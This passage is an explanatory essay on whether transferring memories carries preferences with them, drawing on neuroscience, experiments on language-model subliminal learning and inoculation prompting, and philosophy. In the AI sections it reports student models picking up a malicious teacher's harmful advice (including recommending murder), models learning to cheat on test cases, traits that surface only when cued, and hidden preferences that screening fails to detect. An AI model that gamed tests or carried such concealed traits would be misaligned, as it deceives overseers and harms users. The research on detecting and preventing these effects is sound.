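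The mice wanted water under both rules, so the light changed how they tried to get it without changing what they wanted. The doctor needs the same separation between skills and preferences. But the hippocampal cells could bring back the rule only because the rest of the brain had already learned it. Copying those cells into a mouse that had never seen the maze would not give it the rule, just as a copied index would be useless in the doctor's brain without the surgeon's cortex.

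Memories can also persist without affecting behaviour. Colón and colleagues describe experiments in which a drug disrupted the storage of a fear memory, so mice no longer showed fear in the chamber. When researchers reactivated the engram with light, the fear came back. Watching a recipient's behaviour may therefore not reveal whether a preference was transferred. The doctor might turn down the post at the famous hospital and still have some of the surgeon's ambition, which the right reminder could bring out years later.

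### Liking someone without remembering why

Studies of amnesia show that people can keep a like or dislike after losing the memory that caused it. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described pricking a patient's hand with a hidden pin as they shook hands. She soon forgot the pinprick but was later reluctant to take his hand.

Marcia Johnson and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in 1985, in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia that often follows years of heavy drinking. The patients heard some unfamiliar Korean melodies and later preferred them to melodies they had not heard. People without amnesia also preferred the melodies they had heard, but were much better at recognising them. The patients also saw photographs of two men and heard stories that made one seem good and the other bad. Weeks later, most of the patients preferred the good man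 but could recall almost nothing of the stories.

The doctor needs the reverse, knowledge without the liking. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found something like this in 1995, when they showed patients coloured slides and followed one colour with a startling horn blast. Most people begin to sweat slightly when they see that colour again. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain developed this reaction but could not say which colour went with the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could name the colour but never developed the reaction. A third patient, with damage to both regions, neither developed the reaction nor could name the colour.

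The patient with the damaged amygdala knew about the danger but had not learned to fear it, so human brains can store the knowledge and the fear separately. But she may have disliked the horn as much as anyone. Like the experiments on mice, this one separated knowledge of a danger from a learned reaction to it, and did not address the underlying preference.

Leaving out the amygdala would also not be enough to exclude preferences, because other parts of the brain can learn whom to like. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as Boswell, who had lost the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of his brain. Over several days, one person was always kind to him, another was unpleasant and a third was neutral. When the researchers later showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help, he usually chose the kind person, although he did not recognise any of them.

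These patients also show why leakage could be hard to notice. Parfit's Jane could trace her glimpses of Venice to Paul because they came as vivid scenes, with details that did not fit her own life. If the doctor received the surgeon's liking for a famous hospital without any scene attached, he would have no such details to trace it by, and would probably assume he had always liked the place.

### From one rat to another

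All these experiments separate things within a single brain. Deadwyler and colleagues went further and sent a pattern from one rat's hippocampus to another's. They paired six donors with five recipients in different combinations over 23 sessions.

Each rat had 32 fine wires in its hippocampus, half in an area called CA3 and half in CA1, which receives signals from CA3. In trained rats, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to predict the firing of CA1 cells from the firing of CA3 cells. Some predicted patterns usually came before a correct choice, and they called these strong codes. When a donor produced a strong code as it pressed a lever, a stimulator sent the predicted pattern to the recipient's CA1 within one to three seconds, in pulses that lasted up to three seconds.

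The recipients had practised with delays of no more than about three seconds. They were tested with delays of 8, 12 and 16 seconds, and received the stimulation on half of those trials. This helped them at all three delays, though not enough to match fully trained rats. They were still less accurate after longer delays, as rats normally are.

The researchers used several controls to rule out the possibility that any stimulation would have helped. Performance did not improve with patterns from a scrambled version of the model, with the correct pattern delivered three seconds late, or with patterns that the model derived from the recipient's own brain. Patterns from two different donors were very similar and helped the same recipient almost equally. The stimulation is also unlikely to have simply forced a movement, because it ended many seconds before the rat made its choice.

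A code for one of two levers conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. This code may have conveyed less, because the stimulation may only have strengthened the recipient's own memory of pressing the same lever. A better test would have the donor press the left lever and the recipient the right. If the recipient then behaved as though it had pressed the left lever, the information must have come from the donor.

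To test whether preferences transfer along with a memory, researchers would need two rats with different preferences. They could pair a donor that had learned to love a particular flavour with a recipient indifferent to it, transfer the memory of a lever, and check whether the recipient's taste had changed. This would test only a brief signal about one trial, which seems much less likely to alter a preference than a copy of thirty years of surgical experience.

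But the stimulation may have had lasting effects. In trained rats, Deadwyler and colleagues found that the connections from CA3 to CA1 were stronger after sessions with stimulation than after sessions without it. Sotala and Valpola expected the same of a link between a teacher and a student. If they are right, a transfer that sends only brief signals could still change the recipient permanently, so a test for leakage would need to include retesting the recipient long after the signals stop.

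### Jumpy slugs and wary worms

In the 1960s, several researchers reported that RNA from the brains of trained rats helped untrained rats to learn. Other laboratories could not repeat the results. One group got detailed instructions from the original experimenters, tried five times, using clicks and flashes of light, and failed each time. Most scientists lost interest in the idea.

An experiment on sea slugs revived the idea that memories can be transferred chemically. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* reports that untrained slugs pulled in their siphon, a soft tube that expels water, for about one second after a light touch. Slugs that had received two days of tail shocks kept it in for nearly a minute. The researchers then injected each untrained recipient with RNA from four or five donors. A day later, seven slugs with RNA from shocked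 donors withdrew the siphon for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for seven slugs with RNA from unshocked donors. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked DNA methylation, a chemical process that helps control which genes are active.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) calls this the strongest challenge so far to the view that synapses store memories. David Glanzman, one of the experimenters, called the idea "very controversial" in Science News' *RNA injected from one sea slug into another may transfer memories*. Each group had only seven animals, so other laboratories need to repeat the experiment.

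Even if the slug result holds up, it is weak evidence that knowledge can be transferred. The donors were shocked on the tail, but the recipients were tested with a touch on the siphon. The recipients had become jumpier, but they did not show that they had learned what had happened to the donors or where. This is consistent with what happened in a dish, where RNA from shocked slugs made sensory neurons easier to excite but had no such effect on motor neurons.

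Tiny worms called *C. elegans* are at first attracted to PA14, a bacterium that can kill them, but they learn to avoid it after a day of exposure. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, recounts how Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton found that the worms' descendants also avoided PA14, for up to four generations, without ever having encountered it.

Craig Hunter's group at Harvard tried to repeat this. *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust* reports that the trained worms and their offspring avoided PA14, but that the group could not reliably find the effect in the next generation. Murphy's group blamed a change in the method. In the original test, a poison stopped the worms at the first bacteria they reached. Hunter's group mostly used cold to stop them all at the end, so worms could taste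 PA14, learn that it was harmful and leave before anyone counted them. But MacNeil notes that Hunter's group also used the poison in a few tests and still did not find the effect.

Andres Vidal-Gadea's group at Illinois State University then confirmed avoidance in the second generation. *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports 43 tests of these worms and 38 tests of worms whose ancestors had never been exposed to PA14. MacNeil thinks this makes the original finding more credible, though some unknown difference between the laboratories may also have played a part.

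Studies also report transfer between worms that are not parent and child, which is closer than inheritance to copying from one mind to another. *A natural bacterial pathogen of C. elegans uses a small RNA* reports that worms learned to avoid a harmful bacterium after exposure to liquid in which the offspring of trained mothers had lived. In *Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory*, worms learned to associate a particular chemical with heat. Untrained worms could pick up this association, possibly through tiny packages that the trained worms' neurons released. The association applied only to the chemical used in training.

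Even if all of these findings are correct, the worms, like the slugs, may have received a new dislike and no knowledge of a danger. The worm experiments include nothing like the lever test, which can distinguish the two in rats, and in so simple an animal a single change may both store the knowledge and produce the dislike. These transfers therefore do not show that knowledge and preferences must be transferred together when a brain stores them separately, but they do show that "memory transfer" can mean transferring a reaction without any knowledge that the recipient could use in another way.

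### Implants in people

Some of the scientists who worked on the rats have tested a similar method in people. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported results from patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients looked at images and later had to pick them out. The researchers used a model of each patient's hippocampus to identify the patterns of activity that went with successful memory, and stimulation with those patterns improved performance by about a third.

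In 2024 the team tried to strengthen memories for particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings, in 14 patients. They looked at each patient's results for each kind of image separately and found a clear change in about 22% of cases. Memory improved in almost twice as many of these cases as it worsened. In both studies the patterns came from the patient's own brain, so no preferences could have been transferred from another person.

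People have also sent signals directly between brains, but only very simple ones. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people could see whether a falling block in a video game needed turning, but the third person, who controlled the block, could not. A computer read the first two people's decisions from electrodes on their scalps and sent each decision to the third person using magnetic pulses to the brain. Seeing a flash of light meant one decision, and seeing no flash meant the other. The groups made the right choice about 81% of the time. The players had to agree on this code for the flash to mean anything, so the experiment was closer to sending a coded message than to copying a memory.

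Implants inside the skull now have many more electrodes than the hundreds available when Sotala and Valpola wrote. In 2024, the American company Neuralink began implanting a device with 1,024 electrodes in people. The device lets paralysed users control a computer. That year, surgeons working with another company, Precision Neuroscience, temporarily placed 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain. In late 2025, engineers at Columbia University and their colleagues described a thin chip with 65,536 electrodes that they had tested in pigs and monkeys.

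The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres. Even the Columbia chip has only about one electrode for every 3,000 of them, and it can record from just 1,024 electrodes at a time. Precision's array has about one for every 50,000. Sotala and Valpola thought a full merger would need more than a million connections, and even a million would be almost 250 times as many as Precision used.

Adding electrodes alone would not make a transfer selective. An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near it, while Redondo and colleagues could reactivate one memory because they had genetically labelled its cells as it formed. The surgeon's memories formed over thirty years without such labels. A machine might find some of the cells by recording her brain activity as she recalled an operation, but it would still have to distinguish the cells that store the bleeding from those that store the professor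 at the window.

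## What experiments on artificial neural networks show

Researchers can read and copy every weight in an artificial neural network, so they do not have to search for a memory among unlabelled cells. They can also give a network the same test before and after a transfer, and train a second network as a control. Engineers routinely copy learned content between networks. These experiments can therefore test whether the donor's preferences are transferred too, which the experiment on rats could not.

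Most of the experiments use language models, networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions. A model's "preference" is only a measured tendency to choose or answer in a certain way, such as naming the owl often when asked for its favourite animal. Counting answers can't show whether a preference is core or derived, or whether the model wants anything. The comparison with brains is also weak because two networks can start with exactly the same weights, while no two brains start out identical. Engineers also train networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce a single measure of error, and brains may learn quite differently.

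### Owls in a list of numbers

In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use this to make cheaper versions of large models. Training changes the student's weights until it responds in much the same way as the teacher, but the student never receives the teacher's weights.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also transfer preferences that the teacher's outputs never mention. They called this subliminal learning and published the finding in Nature in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed a teacher to have a favourite, such as owls or a certain tree, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the favourite, then trained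 a student, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest. The student never received the instruction, yet it named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named it 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference.

The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. It also happened with a teacher that gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that when a user told the student model she had had enough of her husband, it recommended killing him. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for Nature, compared the effect to an underwater basket weaving class in which the professor talks only about baskets but drinks and gambles at home, and some of the students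 end up addicted to alcohol and gambling.

A list of numbers gives no reason to prefer owls, so this is leakage, to the extent that a measured tendency can count as a preference. But Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a very simple preference, and they found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this limit. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher. If the student takes one small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, its weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, or at worst at right angles to it.

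A network with only two weights shows why. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with weights of 0 and 0. Let the input (1, 1) stand for a question about owls, and suppose training changes the teacher's weights to 1 and 1, so that it outputs 2 for that question. The student trains only on an unrelated input, (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 1. Training the student to match that output raises its first weight to 1. Its second weight stays at 0 because it is multiplied by 0 and so doesn't affect the output. The student now outputs 1 instead of 0 for the question about owls, although it never trained on that question.

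If the student had started with weights of 3 and 0, the same training would have lowered its first weight to 1, and its response to the question about owls would have fallen from 3 to 1. In general, let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, *x* the unrelated input and *g* the teacher's starting weights minus the student's. The student's step agrees with the teacher's change by an amount proportional to

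*(d · x)² + (g · x)(d · x)*

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With a shared start, *g* is zero and only the square remains, which cannot be negative. Otherwise the second term can outweigh it, as it does here, where the sum is 1 − 3 = −2.

Large networks behave almost this simply over a small enough step, but their training takes many steps. Also, the owl teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than from a change in its weights. The theorem therefore helps explain the result but doesn't strictly apply to it.

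Brockers and colleagues showed that the student and teacher need not share all their starting weights. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network also had auxiliary outputs that this training did not use. A student then learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards it could recognise digits, although it had never trained on them. With enough noise images, matching a single auxiliary output gave the student an accuracy of about 83%. The method still worked, though less well, when the student's inner layers had different starting weights or a different design, as long as its output layers matched the teacher's. If the output layer for digits did not match, the student's accuracy was no better than chance. The student acquired a skill this way, so the effect is not limited to preferences.

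Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the similarity between teacher and student models affects the transfer of preferences. They used Pythia, a family of small language models that includes versions with different starting weights and versions trained on the same text in a different order. Teachers with a favourite animal generated numbers, and students were trained on those numbers. The table shows how many students gave the favourite a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

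| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of text | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing starting weights clearly helps a teacher model pass its preferences to a student, but it isn't necessary. One student whose starting weights differed from its teacher's gained 61 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that preferences can pass between different models when the teacher's outputs cover a broad range of subjects.

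Students with the same starting point as their teacher no longer had a consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues gave all the students more information. Each student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next word. All the students then gave the favourite animal a higher probability than their controls did. The preference also passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some of them from different families. The preference transferred partly because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. When the researchers left those names out of the training, much less of the preference transferred.

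The surgeon and the doctor are strangers, and nobody could match their brains neuron for neuron. If the surgeon's knowledge reached the doctor only through something as limited as a list of numbers, this kind of leakage would probably be slight. It would be greatest between copies of one person, whom Sotala expected to find sharing easiest. Suppose two copies of the doctor live apart for ten years and one becomes ambitious. Sharing knowledge could then make the other ambitious too, and neither would think to guard against it. But a direct link between brains might convey much more than a list of numbers, and then being a stranger to the surgeon may protect the doctor less.

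### How the preference gets into the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the preference to a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a network's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activity with and without an instruction to love, say, cats. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote numbers stopped almost all of the preference from transferring, and adding it without the instruction was enough to transfer the preference. The students developed a similar vector during training, and cancelling it removed more than half of the effect. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not make the original model favour those animals, and none of those preferences transferred through numbers.

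A vector for cats might affect numbers because the two are linked in meaning. For example, a model that favours cats could write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Or the link might be an accident of how one particular network is wired. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones, which teacher and student would share. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that accidental links cause much of it. That would also explain why a different network, with different accidental links, usually learns nothing about cats from the same numbers.

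The two groups disagree about what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in students whose teachers had one, but not in students whose teachers had received an instruction. Both groups used Meta's Llama 3.1, so a difference in models may not explain the disagreement. Blank and colleagues found that in Llama too, the preferences that transferred best tended to be those a vector could produce.

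The preference also builds up gradually. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each number sequence by how much its probability rose when a model was instructed to have the preference. A sequence's score hardly predicted how far one training step on it moved the student towards the preference, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they trained students for 200 steps on groups of sequences with similar scores, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. If the surgeon's memories worked like this, engineers checking them one at a time might find none that looked responsible for her ambition.

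### How reliable the effect is

Other groups have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download, with uneven results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen became less likely to name those animals. Chess moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly than numbers. Restricting the teacher to single digits made the transfer stronger, although the researchers had expected it to leave less room for a hidden preference.

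Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a training method called LoRA, which freezes a network's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments the effect was strongest when the additional set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the original weights instead. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia while training all the weights, so the paper's title goes too far. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends heavily on context. Qwen normally receives a short standard instruction before each conversation. When this instruction was present in both training and testing, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers. When they left the instruction out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves in about 13%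 of its answers, compared with 9% for an untrained model. Similarly, a doctor who acquired the surgeon's skill in an operating theatre might seem unchanged to examiners who interviewed him at home.

Examiners might also look for the wrong preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) had teachers favour one of 30 colours, cities or animals and then measured the student's preference for all 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could multiply the student's probability of naming green by more than its probability of naming emerald. In 75% of 900 such tests, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% of the 900 a closely related one did. Examiners who asked the doctor only about admiration could therefore miss a new interest in money or rank.

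### Learning the skill without the trait

Some researchers aim for the opposite. They train a model on examples that combine something useful with something unwanted, and try to get it to learn only the useful part. This is close to what the doctor needs.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model picks up both habits. But when they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

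They then tried the method on more serious traits. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Training it to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also has this effect to some extent. When each training example began by telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model still wrote insecure code or expressed the odd tastes, but it gave far fewer malicious answers. In preliminary tests, the method also reduced subliminal learning.

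A separate group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), used the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting* to teach a model a skill from bad examples. They trained it on solutions to programming problems, and every solution cheated by working only for the test case the model could see. Ordinary training taught the model to cheat. When the training instructions openly asked for such solutions, it cheated less, and with two of the four wordings tried, it solved more problems correctly than before training. Apparently it learned how to write code from the cheating solutions without learning to cheat as much. The method also reduced flattery, toxic language and reliance on a misleading clue, mostly with little loss of the intended skill.

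The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In the experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. The model may also keep the trait without usually showing it. Tan and colleagues found that certain instructions could still bring out malicious answers, and they suggest that the model may have learned to show the trait only when cued.

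For the doctor, an equivalent might be to pair each of the surgeon's memories with a reminder that she wanted to be admired. His brain could then treat the ambition as part of her situation rather than something to learn. If the effect were the same as in language models, he might go about his work as before but become ambitious whenever something strongly reminded him of her.

Other methods act on the network's internal activity. In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025, engineers add a steering vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of test questions to track how far a student has moved towards the trait, and penalise the student during training whenever it moves outside a narrow band.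 In students trained on numbers generated by a malicious teacher, the penalty reduced the share of malicious answers from 29.55% after ordinary training to 6.45%. The students continued number sequences almost as accurately as before.

All of these methods require engineers to know which trait they want to keep out, because they have to describe or measure it. The surgeon's ambition is easy to name, but if she also dislikes old people and nobody has noticed, including her, nobody would write an instruction against it.

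### Copied weights and written notes

Copying all of a network's weights also copies any preferences stored in them. The opposite approach is to leave the recipient's weights alone and give it written notes to consult. A language model can use any text placed before a question, and its weights are unchanged after the text is removed.

Notes can convey preferences too. The instruction that made the teacher favour owls was a note, and it worked at once. But anyone could read and delete that instruction, unlike the preference hidden in the numbers. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to examine the numbers, and also gave the numbers to a model as examples without training it on them. Neither method identified the preference. So the same numbers that changed a model's preferences when it trained on them had no comparable effect when it only read them.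 These tests were meant to detect hidden content, not to compare notes with training, but they suggest that a recipient that only reads is safer from this kind of leakage.

Van der Weijden and colleagues had no more success finding the preference in the data. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from a control's. Given one of each, it would have identified the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is sometimes stronger. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number was. In Pythia, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer, so an engineer could have found some of the preference by counting how often each number appeared. In another family of models, it preserved at most 36%. Liu and colleagues' scores can also pick out suspicious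 sequences, but only if the engineer has the model and already knows which preference to test for.

Engineers who screened the surgeon's memories for anything about prizes or famous hospitals therefore could not be sure they had removed her ambition. Notes would be easier to check, but they would not give the doctor her skill, and he would have no time to consult them when a graft gave way.

The doctor might also adopt some of the surgeon's preferences as his own habits. In the owl experiment, the teacher generated numbers with a note in its prompt, and a student trained on those numbers kept the preference without ever seeing the note. Similarly, if the doctor followed the surgeon's notes every day, he would be learning from operations he had done her way.

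## How imported knowledge changes the recipient's own preferences

Even if engineers solved all these problems and none of the surgeon's preferences reached the doctor, the doctor's own preferences could still change, because people's preferences depend partly on what they know.

### A chef's memories of liver

Derived preferences are the simplest case. A woman has avoided liver since her school served it grey and dry. She wants her food to taste good and believes liver rarely does. Then she receives a chef's memories, which include hundreds of evenings searing thin slices of liver for a minute on each side.

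Say she values a good meal at 5 and a bad one at −5. Before the transfer, she gave a plate of liver a one-in-ten chance of being good, so it was worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4. She now gives the chef's version a nine-in-ten chance, which makes it worth 4, so she orders it. She still values good and bad meals as she did before.

She might also have ordered the liver because the chef loved it in any form and that preference had transferred to her. If the transfer changed only her beliefs, she will dislike a badly cooked plate as much as she did at school. Her new beliefs could also be wrong, because the chef remembers liver that tasted good to the chef, and it may not taste good to her. That would be a factual mistake, which a few mouthfuls would correct.

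Combining knowledge from two minds can also produce a preference that neither had. Sotala and Valpola warn that coalescence may do this even when the minds share their core preferences. If the woman is an accountant who knows which premises are cheap, and she gains the chef's knowledge of which dishes sell, she may start to want a restaurant. This preference wasn't transferred from the chef, who never wanted one.

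### What experience teaches

Some knowledge may change core preferences too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have known without it, and also changes who they are, for example by replacing their core preferences. Paul's main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is becoming a parent. Tasting an unfamiliar food probably teaches a person what it tastes like without changing who they are.

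Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argued that someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time gains abilities rather than information. They can recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis compares people to a machine that stores facts and also makes a template of every pattern it meets. If the machine has only a full description of a pattern, it lacks no information but cannot recognise the pattern, because it has no template.

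On this view, a doctor who received the surgeon's memory of a standing ovation would become able to imagine one accurately, and might then want one. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, quotes the earlier philosopher Sobel, who wrote that people can be vividly aware of facts and still be "dead to the import" of them. The doctor always knew that surgeons enjoy admiration, but if he has only now grasped what there is to enjoy, his new desire may be a response to something he had missed.

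It is unclear how often knowledge itself causes the change in core preferences. A new father learns what it is like to hold his child, but he also has a child to care for, and either could change his preferences. Someone who received only his memories would have the knowledge without the child, and might feel no different about having children. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, lists as an open question whether the new knowledge has to come before the change in preferences or whether the two can happen together. Researchers have recorded both kinds of change after giving people psychedelic drugs in a laboratory. Those studies can't settle the question for memory transfer, because a drug may alter what people care about without teaching them anything.

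It is also debatable whether a quasi-memory can teach what an experience is like. In the argument that Lewis was answering, "counterfeit traces" of the experience would do as well as the experience itself, and Lewis did not dispute this. But Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, argues that although a person can know from books that going to war feels a certain way, they need to have felt it themselves to know it in what Cath calls a phenomenal way. A copied memory of someone else's war seems to fall short of this, unless reliving it counts as an experience of one's own. *Knowing what it's like* (2023), published in *Philosophical Perspectives*, argues that such knowledge comes in degrees. If that is right, even a faint copy could give the doctor a rough idea of applause, which may be enough to make him want it.

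A copied memory could mislead its recipient about their own tastes. Paul holds that tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches people both what it is like and how they value it. Someone who received the memory from a durian lover would learn what it tastes like, but might also remember the lover's delight. They could then be confident that they would enjoy durian, only to hate it when they ate it themselves.

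### Choosing for a changed self

The doctor has to decide in advance whether to accept the surgeon's memories. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them. They cannot imagine a kind of experience they have never had, and they do not know what they will care about afterwards.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that this person may have gone through the transformation earlier. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that delights everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing authentically, because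 the values they use are not their own. Villiger cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This suggests that transformative choices are not especially difficult, though people may be poor at predicting their feelings in both cases.

If a transfer can change people's preferences, their being glad of it afterward is weaker evidence that it served them well. Everyone who has received a surgeon's memories might be glad of it only because the transfer changed what makes them glad.

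Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should gather evidence about how their preferences are likely to change, and then combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each self a weight. Suppose the doctor values his present life at 6 and the life of an ambitious surgeon at 2, but would value the ambitious life at 9 after the transfer. If he declines, his life is worth 6 to him both now and later. If he accepts and gives his later self a weight of *w*, the result is worth

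*2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w*

so he should accept if *w* is more than 4/7.

Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests have to be balanced against their own. The calculation also requires a common scale, since a 9 for the ambitious man has to mean the same as a 9 for the contented one. Pettigrew suggests a way to construct such a scale, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its success an open question. As it stands, the calculation also doesn't account for how the later self acquired its preferences, so a transfer that leaked ambition into the doctor would score as well as one that gave him good reasons to become ambitious.

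### When the old concepts no longer fit

New knowledge can also replace the concepts in which a person's preferences are stated. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for artificial agents. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If a programmer defines the agent's goal in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent might want to keep a room at a certain temperature and understand temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it now wants.

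In De Blanc's small example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each square of the new model into a set of probabilities over the old model's squares, so that the new model can inherit the old values. With a second translation in the opposite direction, each model should be able to reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose the agent is on the fifth square of the new model and steps left. The fifth square translates into the old model's fourth square, and a step left leads to the third. Translating back gives a probability of about 72% for the new model's fourth square and about 28% for its middle square. In the new model, the agent is certain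 to land on the fourth square, so the translations are slightly wrong. His program adjusted them to minimize the total error, including errors about what the agent would see.

The table shows the best result from ten runs. De Blanc considered only the goal in the third column, and the last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal.

| New square | Old square it matches | Value if the agent wanted the right end | Value if the agent wanted the old second square |
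|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | About ½ |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, but the agent that wanted the second square now also partly wants the middle one. Nobody gave it this new preference, and it is hard to say whether the agent is right to have it.

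The doctor could be in a similar position. He wants his neighbours to be well, and he has always sorted them roughly into the well, the poorly and the dying. The surgeon distinguishes much finer grades of risk. When he looks at a cheerful farmer with a slowly narrowing artery, he has to decide whether that man is "well", and her knowledge does not determine the answer. He might adopt the dividing line that comes most easily to her, which she may have drawn where operations become interesting. Her preferences would then influence what he wants for the farmer, even though none of them had been copied.

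De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also works best when the two models have nearly the same structure. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. The believer's wish to do God's will has no obvious counterpart in the new model of the world, so there may be nothing to translate it into. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), criticizes writers for usually choosing examples where the right answer is moderately obvious, and gives one where it isn't.

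People may avoid many of these crises by not fully adopting the new concepts. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggests that they mostly keep their old picture of the world and their old values, and use modern physics only for particular purposes. The doctor could likewise use the surgeon's grades of risk in the operating theatre and still want his neighbours to be well in the old sense.

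### A test for leakage

If the doctor's core preferences move towards the surgeon's, the examiners need to know whether he changed his mind for a reason or whether her preferences were transferred too. They could ask whether he would have changed in the same way if he had learned the same facts by ordinary means, such as reading or conversation. The woman who ordered liver passes this test, because a good cookbook would have had the same effect. The language models that came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers fail it, because nobody learns anything about owls from such lists.

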